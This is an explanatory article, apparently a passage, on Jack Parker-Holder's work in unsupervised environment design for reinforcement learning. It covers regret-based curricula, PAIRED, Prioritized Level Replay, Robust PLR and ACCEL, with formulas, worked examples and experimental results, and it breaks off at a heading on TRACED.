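# Jack Parker-Holder's work on unsupervised environment design and automatic curricula

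## Training levels, regret and the methods before 2021

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. As the agent (the student) trains, a second process (the teacher) keeps choosing or building its training situations and adapts them to what the student cannot yet do. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the problem and defined it mathematically. Jack Parker-Holder, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote two of the central papers that followed.

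Parker-Holder was third author of *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Robust PLR, a method that trains the student only on replayed levels. Minqi Jiang and Michael Dennis led that work with equal credit. Parker-Holder and Jiang were joint first authors of *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which presented ACCEL, a method that makes new levels by making small edits to old ones. In those years he was a doctoral student at Oxford under Stephen Roberts and an intern at Meta's AI laboratory in London, according to TWIML AI's *Jack Parker-Holder*. He now leads the World Models team at Google DeepMind, where he started the Genie project in 2022, according to SXSW London's *Jack Parker-Holder*. Genie is a series of models that generate interactive worlds. Hadsell,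 Rivas and Qi (2026) announced its latest version in *Genie 4* in October 2026.

UED addresses the brittleness of agents built on deep neural networks. Such agents have had great success at Go and StarCraft, but Jiang, Dennis and colleagues note that they often fail in an environment only slightly different from the one they trained in. More varied training helps, but somebody has to choose the variations. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can be arranged in very many ways, including in stacks, and the developer may not know which arrangements are typical. Even a developer who knew every awkward case would need a long time to write them all down.

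In UED, the developer only has to supply an underspecified environment, which is a simulator with some features left open. These features are called free parameters and written θ. In a maze, they might be the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point; in a racing game, they might be the bends of the track. Setting θ to a specific value produces a level, which is one fully specified version of the environment. The mazes of Dennis and colleagues have 169 free tiles and up to 50 walls, which allows more than 10^40 layouts, so a student can only ever see a tiny fraction of them.

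A student's policy, π, is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. The return is the total reward the student collects in one episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. The value V(π, θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ. A student can have a high value on one level and zero on another, and the teacher decides which of the two it should practise.

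### Three kinds of teacher

The simplest teacher, domain randomization, draws levels at random and takes no account of the student. It has had successes, including OpenAI's work on a robot hand. But in a space of mazes, randomly placed walls seldom line up into corridors, so the student rarely sees anything like a real maze. The difficulty also stays the same however good the student becomes.

A minimax teacher instead looks for the level on which the student's return is lowest. It adapts to the student, but the surest way to keep the return low is to make the task impossible. Dennis and colleagues saw this with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, when they let a teacher apply extra torques to its joints. They limited the teacher's strength at first and raised the limit over 300 training iterations. Once the limit was gone, the minimax teacher drove the student's reward to zero, where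 it stayed for the rest of training.

Their own proposal was a teacher that maximizes regret, the best achievable return on a level minus the student's return on it:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π′ ranges over all possible policies. An impossible level has a regret of zero, because nobody could have done better there than the student did. An invented example shows how the three teachers part ways:

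| Level | Best return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Walled-off maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomization gives each level a third of the training time. The minimax teacher picks the walled-off maze, where the student earns no reward and can learn nothing. The regret-maximizing teacher picks the solvable maze, where regret is 0.6. If the student then improves to 0.75 there, its regret on that maze drops to 0.05. This is less than its regret of 0.1 in the open room, so the teacher switches to the open room. With many levels, this switching produces a curriculum without anyone having ranked the levels by difficulty.

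Regret also favours easy levels among those the student fails. If faster solutions get a higher reward, a short maze might have a best return of 0.9 and a long one 0.5. A student that fails both has a regret of 0.9 on the short maze and 0.5 on the long one, so it is given the short one first.

### What minimax regret guarantees

The student and a regret-maximizing teacher play a zero-sum game. The best achievable return on a level does not depend on the student, so when the student raises its return on the teacher's levels, its regret there falls by the same amount. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The teacher's equilibrium strategy is generally a mixture of levels, because the student would learn any single level the teacher favoured.

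At such an equilibrium the student has a minimax regret policy, which is the policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for decisions in which nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Dennis and colleagues matched domain randomization to Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely, and the minimax teacher to Abraham Wald's rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible.

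Dennis and colleagues support Savage's minimax regret rule with a theorem. Suppose every return counts as either a success or a failure, the worst success exceeds the best failure by some gap, and returns within each class differ by less than that gap. Suppose also that a single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then any minimax regret policy also succeeds on all those levels. To see why, note that the all-succeeding policy has regret smaller than the gap on every level, because its return is always in the same class as the best achievable one. A minimax regret policy's maximum regret is no higher, so it is also smaller than the gap. Failing on a solvable level would mean regret of at least the gap, so a minimax regret policy cannot fail there.

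The other two rules lack this property. In one of the paper's counterexamples, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Wald's rule selects A because its worst score is higher, even though A never succeeds. In another counterexample, a safe policy succeeds on all five levels, earning 75 on each. Five rival policies each earn 100 on four levels and fail with 0 on the fifth, which is different for each rival. Under random levels, every rival beats the safe policy with an average of 80. Minimax regret selects the safe policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each rival.

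Writers on UED often shorten the theorem to the claim that a minimax regret policy solves all solvable levels. The ACCEL paper does so in its introduction, while Jiang, Dennis and colleagues keep the conditions that this must be possible and that success must be sufficiently well defined. No policy can solve both of two levels that look identical to the student but require opposite turns, with no time to go back. The mazes of Dennis and colleagues also do not meet the theorem's condition on returns. A student that reaches the goal at step M, out of at most T, gets a return of 1 − 0.9 · M/T, and one that fails gets 0. Successful returns therefore range from 0.1 to nearly 1, a much wider spread than the gap of 0.1 between failure and the lowest success. With these returns, a minimax regret policy might give up on a long maze whose best return is 0.2, at a regret of only 0.2, if that kept its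 regret down elsewhere.

### PAIRED: a teacher that learns to build levels

Regret cannot be computed exactly because nobody knows the best achievable return on an arbitrary level. Dennis and colleagues worked around this by adding a second agent. In their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), a teacher builds levels for the student, called the protagonist, and the second agent, called the antagonist, plays the same levels.

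Each round starts with the teacher building a level. In the maze experiments it places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one object per step. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The teacher and the antagonist both receive it as their reward, while the protagonist learns to minimize it. If the teacher walls off the goal, both agents score zero and the teacher gets no reward, so it is rewarded only for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. In some runs the two agents trained on their ordinary reward instead, which led to more complex behaviour, perhaps because the regret estimate is noisy.

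The guarantee carries over under two conditions. The three players must be at a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and teacher must jointly play a best response to the protagonist. The pair then acts as a single opponent in a zero-sum game, so the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. Without the second condition, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. The theory also does not show that training will reach an equilibrium.

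PAIRED clearly beat the alternatives on hard mazes, though its students still failed most trials. Dennis and colleagues measured zero-shot transfer, meaning performance on unseen levels without further training, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On a human-designed level called Labyrinth, PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students of the minimax teacher and none for domain randomization. On another, called Maze, PAIRED students succeeded in 18% of trials, and students trained with either alternative failed every time.

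The weak point is the teacher, which has to learn level design by reinforcement learning. It makes about fifty placements before it gets a score, then must work out which of them helped. Early in training, the score may carry no information. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that went through the grid tile by tile and could fill any number of tiles with walls. The longest paths its students learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version the researchers adopted. They suspected that the untrained teacher was producing mostly impossible mazes, on which regret is always zero. Even a teacher that learns well adapts only through gradual updates to its network, so it lags behind a student that is also changing. In a car-racing game, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found that the teacher failed in a different way, exploiting the antagonist's particular strengths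 and producing simpler tracks as training went on.

### Prioritized Level Replay: a teacher that only selects

A teacher doesn't need to build levels if it can choose well among them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) took this approach the year before Parker-Holder's first paper on the subject. Its method, PLR, works without control over how levels are generated, as long as each level has an identifier, such as the random seed that produced it, so that the student can play the level again.

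PLR keeps a level buffer, a store of levels the student has visited. Before each episode, it decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay a stored one. In experiments with a fixed set of training levels, the probability of replay equalled the fraction of the set the student had already seen, so replay gradually replaced drawing new levels. The student plays the chosen level with its current policy and learns from the episode, and PLR then gives the level a new score.

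The score stands for how much the student could still learn there. Like many reinforcement-learning agents, the student carries a running prediction of the return still to come. At each step t the prediction error δₜ is the reward just received, plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. PLR combines these errors over an episode of T steps:

S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ |

The inner sum runs from step t to the end of the episode, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors lose weight. A large S means that the episode went much better or much worse than the student expected. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel reasoned that this happens mostly on levels at the edge of the student's ability, because the student correctly predicts success on levels it has mastered and failure on levels far beyond it, but keeps making wrong predictions on levels where it only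 sometimes succeeds.

PLR then ranks the stored levels by score and weights each by 1/rank, raised to a power that sets how strongly rank counts. Scores go out of date as the student changes, so the method mixes in a preference for levels it has not replayed for a while:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

Suppose three stored levels, again invented, have plain 1/rank weights, which give them score shares of 55%, 27% and 18%. If the student last played them 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago, their staleness shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. With ρ at 0.1, the replay probabilities are about 50%, 28% and 22%. The top-ranked level is still the most likely to be replayed, but the level played least recently rises from 18% to about 22%.

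On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games. Combined with an existing method that alters the images the agent sees, it raised test returns by more than 76% over standard training. PLR is also easy to add, since it changes only the order in which the agent trains on levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses the same buffer and mixture of score and staleness.

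PLR had no theory of the policy that training would produce. "Prioritized Level Replay" supports its score with plausible reasoning and results, but the score measures prediction error, which is different from regret. On a slippery floor where even the best policy sometimes falls, returns vary between episodes whatever the student does. The student's predictions therefore stay inaccurate, and PLR can keep replaying the level long after the student's regret there has reached zero.

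## Robust PLR: training only on selected high-regret levels

PAIRED's teacher was slow and unreliable but came with a guarantee, which PLR's faster teacher lacked. In Parker-Holder's first paper on the subject, Jiang and colleagues put both methods into one framework, dual curriculum design, and used it to fix PLR. In this framework, two teachers share one student. A generator makes new levels, and a curator selects stored levels for replay. PAIRED has only a regret-seeking generator, PLR has a random generator and a curator, and domain randomization has only a random generator.

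### Two teachers in one game

Suppose the curator supplies each level with probability p and the generator with probability 1 − p. The student tries to maximize its average return over this mixture, and each teacher tries to maximize its own payoff. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, at a Nash equilibrium of this three-player game, the student and the mixture of levels are also close to an equilibrium of the two-player game with either teacher alone. If B is the largest possible difference between the two teachers' payoffs, neither side could gain more than 2B(1 − p) by changing strategy alone in the game with the curator, or more than 2Bp in the game with the generator. The teachers do not influence each other, so each already makes its best reply to the student, and the only loss comes from the levels that the other teacher chose.

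Corollary 1 applies the theorem to PLR, on the assumption that the curator maximizes true regret. If every return lies between B− and B+, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case regret by at most

2(B+ − B−)(1 − p)

If returns range from 0 to 1, the excess regret is at most 0.2 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, the replay rate used for PLR in the paper's experiments, the limit is 1, which adds no constraint because regret can never exceed 1.

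The inequality printed in the corollary is reversed. Under it, the student's worst-case regret is at least the optimum minus this amount, which is trivially true because no policy can beat the optimum. The surrounding text and the proof in Jiang and colleagues' appendix show that they intended an upper bound.

That upper limit is correct, but it can be tightened. Let R* be the lowest achievable worst-case regret. A minimax regret policy has regret of at most R* on every level, so its average regret on the mixture is also at most R*. The student does as well as possible on the mixture, so its average regret there is no higher. A share p of the mixture consists of the levels where the student's regret is highest, so p times its worst-case regret is at most R*. Its worst-case regret is therefore at most R*/p, which is twice the optimum when p = 0.5.

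Random levels can still do real damage. The appendix constructs a case that looks like this when p is 0.5:

| Policy | Special level 1 | Special level 2 | Each of many ordinary levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| D | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The curator divides its half of the training evenly between the two special levels, and the generator's half consists almost entirely of ordinary ones. Over the whole mixture, policies A and B average about 0.25 and policies C and D average 0.26, so the student settles on an even mix of C and D. That mix has a regret of 0.74 on each special level, while an even mix of A and B would have a regret of 0.5. If the student trained only on the curator's levels, A and B would average 0.5 against 0.26 for C and D, and the student would choose the more robust mix of A and B.

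The paper therefore gives the counterintuitive advice to train on less data. The student does learn something from random levels, but training on them favors policies that do well on ordinary levels over policies that do well in the worst cases. In the corollary's notation, the remedy is to set p to 1 for training. The paper's text recommends setting p to 0 because, by that point, p has been redefined as the random generator's share.

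### The algorithm

Robust PLR keeps PLR's training loop, except that it does not update the policy when the student plays a new level. It only uses the episode to compute a score for the level. If the level buffer has room, the algorithm adds the level. Otherwise, if the new level has a higher score than the stored level with the lowest replay probability, it replaces that level. The buffer held 4,000 levels in the maze experiments and 8,000 in the racing experiments.

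Replay works as in PLR, and the student learns only from levels the curator has selected. With a replay rate of 0.5, half of the student's play serves only to find levels.

The same paper introduced REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED), which uses PAIRED's learned teacher as the generator. The protagonist and antagonist each have a separate buffer. On a new level, both play without learning while the teacher learns from the difference in their returns. They train only on replayed levels. Corollary 2 shows that if both teachers maximize true regret, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium. Every level in the mixture then has the highest regret available, so combining the two teachers' levels doesn't lower the regret.

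### Two estimates of regret

The guarantee requires a curator that ranks levels by regret, and PLR's original score measured the size of prediction errors in either direction. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with one of two estimates. Positive value loss keeps the original formula but counts only errors in the student's favour:

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

The idea is that when a student does better than it predicted, it has shown that more return is available than it usually gets. The estimate is heavily biased, as the paper acknowledges, because it measures the student against its own current policy. If the student never finds a better route, no positive error will indicate that one exists.

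Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level, R_max, as a stand-in for the best achievable return:

(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

Here V(sₜ) is the student's prediction, at step t, of its remaining return. R_max, the highest return the student has achieved on the level, doesn't fall if the student's policy later gets worse, which removes some of the bias. But R_max approximates the optimal return well only if the student has already played the level well at least once.

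MaxMC and positive value loss can both rank a mastered level above an unsolved one. In a maze whose best possible return is 0.8, a student that has never reached the goal and correctly predicts a return of 0 has a true regret of 0.8, but both formulas give a score of 0. Another student always takes the best route but predicts a return of only 0.5, perhaps because it sees a small part of the maze at a time and cannot tell this maze from harder ones. Its true regret is 0, but MaxMC gives 0.3 and positive value loss is also above zero.

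### Results on mazes and race tracks

The 2021 experiments used MaxMC for the mazes and positive value loss for the race tracks. PLR and Robust PLR used the same score in each environment, so comparing them isolates the effect of the missing updates.

In the maze experiments, each method trained students for 250 million steps in 10 runs, on mazes with up to 25 wall blocks. With 50 blocks, random mazes were complex enough for domain randomization to produce strong students, and the methods were hard to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED did worse than domain randomization when both had 50 blocks. Dennis and colleagues had given their randomization baseline only 25 blocks, which weakens their evidence that PAIRED is better.

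The racing experiments used an extended version of CarRacing, a game in which the student steers from an image of the track. The generator made each track from a closed curve defined by 12 randomly placed control points. After 5 million training steps, again in 10 runs, the students drove on copies of 20 real Formula One tracks, which are too intricate to describe with 12 points.

| Method | Mean return, 8 unseen mazes | Mean return, 20 Formula One tracks |
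|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

The racing result is the stronger evidence for training on less data. Robust PLR beat PLR by 126 points (p < 0.001) with half as many gradient updates. It also beat AttentionAgent, the previous best agent for the game, which had trained for 8.2 billion steps and scored 477 points. That score comes from a single trained agent.

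In the mazes, the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 is within the margin of error. Robust PLR was significantly better than PLR only when both had made the same number of updates. Robust PLR needed 500 million steps to make that many, and it reached 0.7. The advantage of replay over PAIRED is much clearer. Well before 250 million steps, both versions of PLR had overtaken the PAIRED students that Dennis and colleagues had trained for 3 billion steps.

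REPAIRED improved greatly on PAIRED but fell below domain randomization on the race tracks, despite having the same guarantee at equilibrium as Robust PLR. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train the teacher. The researchers tuned every method's settings on three of the test mazes and three of the test tracks, so those six were not entirely new.

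### What the scores track

These results don't show that the curator was selecting for regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. They took the best student PLR had trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They then compared each level's score with the student's success rate on that level.

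MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. It should have fallen, because among solvable levels with a single reward for reaching the goal, regret falls as success rises. Positive value loss was weakly related to intermediate difficulty, but it was so noisy that mastered levels ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's predictions are the cause, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot accurately predict its reward. In PLR's level buffers, the student already succeeded in about 85% of attempts on average.

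They proposed a different score, learnability, which is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate. The success rate reflects how often the student will experience success, and the failure rate reflects how much it could still improve. A level the student solves half the time scores 0.25, the maximum. One it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. The levels in PLR's buffers had an average learnability of 0.01 to 0.02.

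Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), periodically tests the student on thousands of random levels and trains it on the most learnable ones, whose learnability averaged 0.22. In JaxNav, it drew 5,000 levels every 50 updates and kept 100. To compare methods, they tested each student on 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at its results on the share where it did worst. SFL produced more robust students than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization in JaxNav and in standard mazes. On hand-designed mazes, most methods performed about equally.

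Further experiments by Rutherford and colleagues show that the weak part of the method was its estimate of regret, not the aim of maximizing it. In JaxNav, SFL performed as well with a near-exact measure of regret, the failure rate on levels known to be solvable, as it did with learnability. The same measure performed poorly when they allowed unsolvable levels, because failure rate does not distinguish impossible levels from hard ones. PLR also performed better when it scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC.

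Estimating learnability requires many extra trials, and the measure, as defined, applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. It also gives a score of 0 to solvable levels that the student has never solved, although regret may be greatest on those levels. Despite these limits, later work has adopted it, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

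Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returned to estimating regret. Their score, maximised negative advantage, looks for moments when the student's prospects were good and then got worse. Suppose that a student starts with a predicted return of 0.3, reaches a corridor from which it predicts 0.7, and then wanders off. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is deterministic, a policy that walked to the corridor and carried on from there would earn about 0.7. The student's regret at the start is therefore at least 0.4. In general,

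Regret ≥ maxₜ [ rewards up to step t + γᵗ V(sₜ) ] − V(s₀)

where the rewards are discounted too. The final score compares the best prospect over the next few steps with where the student actually ended up, and averages this over different numbers of steps and over the whole episode. Because V can be too optimistic, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved.

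They tested the score in ordinary mazes, in mazes where a locked door may block the way until the student fetches a key, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table shows the average share of hand-designed test levels solved, over eight runs:

| Method | Mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR with positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
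| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with maximised negative advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |

The problem is clearest in the key mazes. Few random mazes require the key, and the two older estimates steered training so strongly away from the ones that do that PLR did worse than no curriculum. Maximised negative advantage corrected this, but it did not improve results in Sokoban, where it did worse than MaxMC when combined with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC is better suited to games where most solvable random levels are already hard.

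The ranking changes again in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026), which used PLR to select among as many as 80,000 recorded traffic scenes. MaxMC was the most reliable of the regret estimates, while learnability worked well at every scale and was strongest on the largest set.

The guarantee depends on the size of the estimation error. If a score never differed from true regret by more than 0.05, a curator that maximized it would add at most 0.1 to the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium. But positive value loss and MaxMC can be wrong by the entire regret on a solvable level that the student always fails. A student could then reach an equilibrium in which it fails every maze that needs a key, and the curator would have no reason to select those mazes. The curator in Corollary 1 is available in practice only for environments simple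 enough to compute regret exactly.

Later evidence on training with less data is also mixed. When Rutherford and colleagues varied the share of random levels in SFL's training, students in JaxNav did best with none, while students in mazes did slightly better with half. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PLR and SFL tend to work best when some training levels are random. Robust PLR is also slower than PLR, taking 84 minutes in JaxNav to make as many updates as PLR made in 42.

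### Convergence, generators and free parameters

As with PAIRED, the theory does not show that training will reach a Nash equilibrium, a limit that Jiang and colleagues stressed. Monette and colleagues have since proved convergence for a related method, in which the teacher adjusts the probability of each stored level by small gradient steps. The proof covers regret but not learnability, and the equilibrium is a weaker kind, where neither side can gain noticeably from a small change. The version they ran also differs from the one they analysed. In mazes where they could compute regret exactly, the version they ran with true regret strongly outperformed all the other methods, including the same method with learnability, on the worst-case levels.

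Robust PLR also depends on its generator, because it can select only levels that the generator has produced. Jiang and colleagues expected random search to fail in larger spaces, and Mead and colleagues' results support this. When students trained on key mazes of 21 by 21 cells, those using PLR with maximised negative advantage as the level score solved 43% of the test levels. With the same level score, students trained using a learned generator that builds each maze while the student explores it solved 80%, though training took about four times as long.

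The last limit is that the developer still has to choose the free parameters. For example, a curriculum can't prepare the student for icy roads if the driving simulator can vary the road's bends but not its grip.

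## ACCEL: making harder levels by small edits

Robust PLR generates levels at random, so in a large design space it seldom finds useful ones, especially once the student has improved. It replays the good levels it finds but never modifies them. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduces ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds an editor that alters the stored levels.

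### POET: evolving levels for specialists

ACCEL took its evolutionary approach from *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker together with the agents that had to cross them. Each course has its own agent. POET starts with a single flat course, then repeatedly alters courses, trains each agent on its own course, and tests whether an agent from one course does better on another than that course's own agent.

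POET can make altered copies of a course once the course's agent scores at least 200 on it; a score of 230 counts as solving it. POET makes 512 copies and discards those on which the agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to the copies that differ most from earlier courses. When there are more than 20 active courses, POET removes the oldest.

The transfers between courses were essential. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it on a course with stumps learned to stand up and jump, and POET moved that copy back to the flat course. After further training there, it scored 349, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. With transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses that Wang and colleagues called extremely challenging, meaning those that combined high stumps,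 wide gaps and very rough ground.

POET produces a population of specialists rather than one capable student, and it provides no way to choose among them for a new course. Its limits of 50 and 300 suit only this walker's scoring system, so a developer would have to find new ones for every other environment.

### ACCEL's loop

ACCEL trains a single student and uses estimated regret in place of POET's hand-set limits. It first fills part of the level buffer from a generator, which in the main experiments makes only empty rooms or nearly flat ground. After that it mixes new and replayed levels as Robust PLR does, choosing replay 80% of the time in mazes and 90% of the time for the walker. A replay round has four steps:

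1. The student plays the stored level and learns from it.
2. The editor copies the level and makes a few random changes. In mazes it makes five, each adding or removing a block or moving the goal. For the walker it makes three, each raising or lowering one terrain parameter by a small step.
3. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL computes its positive value loss, the regret estimate that counts only better-than-expected results.
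4. If the score is high enough, the edited level enters the buffer. ACCEL also updates the score of the original.

Suppose the buffer is full and a new level needs a score above 0.10 to get in. The student has just trained on a room with a short wall between it and the goal, which it can pass on either side. The editor extends the wall to the left edge, so that only the right side is open. The student reaches the goal on some attempts, doing better than it predicted, so the level scores 0.15 and ACCEL adds it to the buffer. Later the curator replays this maze, and the editor closes the gap on the right as well. The student can no longer reach the goal, so it hardly ever does better than it predicted. The new level scores close to 0, and ACCEL discards it. The maze with one gap stays in the buffer, and the editor can still make other levels from it.

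ACCEL would probably also drop a solvable maze that was far too hard, because a student that always fails gets a score near 0 there too. Small edits reduce this problem because they usually start from a level where the student has some success.

The method assumes that regret varies smoothly with the free parameters, so that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. This assumption can fail, as when a single block seals a maze and takes its regret from high to zero. But ACCEL needs only a reasonable share of its edits to be useful, because scoring removes the others. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one line of mazes to see whether the edits accumulated into harder mazes. Students saved at four stages of training could all solve the maze from generation 27, but only the two most experienced could get a high return on the one from generation 63.

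ACCEL's student, like Robust PLR's, learns only from replayed levels, so Corollary 1 guarantees it a minimax regret policy at equilibrium under the same conditions. Since both methods have this guarantee, the case for edited levels over random ones rests on experiments.

### Results in mazes and on rough ground

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL with two generators, one that made only simple levels and one that made the same random levels used for Robust PLR. The maze figures below are averages over 5 training runs and 12 test mazes. The walker figures are averages over 10 runs and 6 types of terrain, where a return of about 300 is very good.

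| Method | Mazes solved | Walker's return |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, simple start | 90% | 202.8 |
| ACCEL, random start | 88% | 140.9 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 102.5 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61.1 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −2.9 |
| Minimax teacher | 5% | −6.3 |

In the mazes, ACCEL's lead over Robust PLR is statistically significant with either generator. ACCEL used 13% more steps than Robust PLR for the same number of updates, which is too few to explain its lead. The figures for PAIRED and the minimax teacher come from Jiang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, so the comparison with them is less exact. The researchers also chose ACCEL's settings using three of the twelve test mazes.

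The students had trained on grids of 15 by 15 cells. On mazes of 51 by 51, where an episode can last more than 5,000 steps, ACCEL's students succeeded in 53% of trials and Robust PLR's in 25%. The successful students roughly followed the wall on their left, a rule that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On mazes of 101 by 101, ACCEL's students succeeded in 7% to 8% of trials, depending on the generator, and Robust PLR's in 4%.

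The walker experiments used BipedalWalker, where Wang and colleagues had tested POET. Eight parameters set the terrain's stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness. Most random terrain is too hard for a beginner, and a student that keeps falling may learn to stand still because it loses 100 points for each fall. ACCEL's advantage was greatest on stumps, where its students averaged 189 points, compared with 8 for Robust PLR's. On BipedalWalkerHardcore, a standard course with mixed obstacles, ACCEL's students averaged 236. A student trained only on that course for a billion steps scored 239, so ACCEL's students did almost as well there while gaining wider ability.

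In a further test with five terrain parameters and longer training, students attempted new courses that each met all three criteria for "extremely challenging". ACCEL's students solved 12% of them, compared with 1% for Robust PLR and 2% for ALP-GMM, an older method that adapts the terrain to the student's recent performance.

ACCEL's results were weaker in a small grid with lava, which ends the episode on contact. It did best on random test levels, solving 35% of those with 20 lava tiles, compared with 25% for Robust PLR. But on a human-designed level it succeeded in only 5% of trials, no more than domain randomization.

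### Editing and starting simple

To test the editor's contribution, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited mazes with an equal number of extra random ones. After 10,000 updates, half the usual training, this version solved 58% of test mazes, compared with 79% for ACCEL and 69% for Robust PLR. The extra random levels therefore did not help, and ACCEL's gain came from editing. An editor trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the level's score reached 74%. The difference from random editing is within the margin of error, but it suggests that a learned editor is not worth its added complexity here.

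Starting simple made almost no difference in mazes, but for the walker it added more than editing did. Editing random terrain raised Robust PLR's return by 38 points, and starting from nearly flat ground added another 62. The second gain still depends on editing, because Robust PLR has no editor and would never get beyond the easy terrain.

### How ACCEL compares with POET

POET searches for hard courses and a specialist for each, while ACCEL trains one student for all of them. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not run POET because it needs too much compute. They did run a minimax teacher, which has what they regard as POET's objective but lacks its hand-set limits. Those limits keep POET's courses solvable, so the teacher's poor result is weak evidence about POET.

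Parker-Holder and his colleagues compared the courses that ACCEL and POET produced. In the test with five parameters, ACCEL's buffer held a growing share of extremely challenging courses, although the method doesn't reward high parameter values. POET needed to transfer agents between courses to reach that level of difficulty.

ACCEL can produce such courses, but its students rarely complete them. The researchers took six extremely challenging courses that POET had solved and tested ACCEL's students on terrain with the same parameters. The average success rate was between 0% and 3% on five of them and 12% on the sixth. Nine of the ten training runs produced a student that solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. The test was harder than POET's own, because each POET specialist had to master only one fixed layout, while ACCEL's students met a new layout on every attempt.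 The evidence supports the claim that ACCEL's levels reach similar complexity, but it does not show that its students can match POET's specialists on the courses those specialists solved.

ACCEL used far less computation than POET, though the paper gives two figures for the difference. ACCEL used less than 0.05% of POET's steps according to the introduction and less than 0.5% according to the results. The second figure fits the settings that Wang and colleagues published for POET. A POET run had up to 25,200 iterations with 20 courses, 512 trial policies per course and at most 2,000 steps per trial, or up to about 516 billion steps, not counting the transfer tests. ACCEL's 2.07 billion steps are 0.4% of that. The direct comparison with POET used longer ACCEL runs, which at the same rate would come to about 0.7%. ACCEL ran on one GPU, while POET took about ten days on 256 CPU cores.

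### Where small edits fall short

Descendants of a few successful levels can come to dominate the buffer. In the lava grid, Parker-Holder and colleagues measured the share of the highest-scoring levels that descended from ten original ones. This share was much higher with a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random levels than with a buffer of 10,000 and a new random level in 10% of rounds. The student with the more varied buffer also did better on test levels.

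ACCEL has no term that rewards variety, and the researchers expected larger design spaces to need one. They suggested borrowing a novelty measure from POET's successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), because the measure does not depend on the details of one environment. However, it relies on a population of agents, and ACCEL needs little compute largely because it does not use a population.

Some environments may also have no simple starting level. An empty room is easy to build and easy to solve, but in hide-and-seek, levels that are easy for the agent may need a more complex design. The walker results show how much worse ACCEL can perform without an easy start.

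### TRACED: the same loop with a different score

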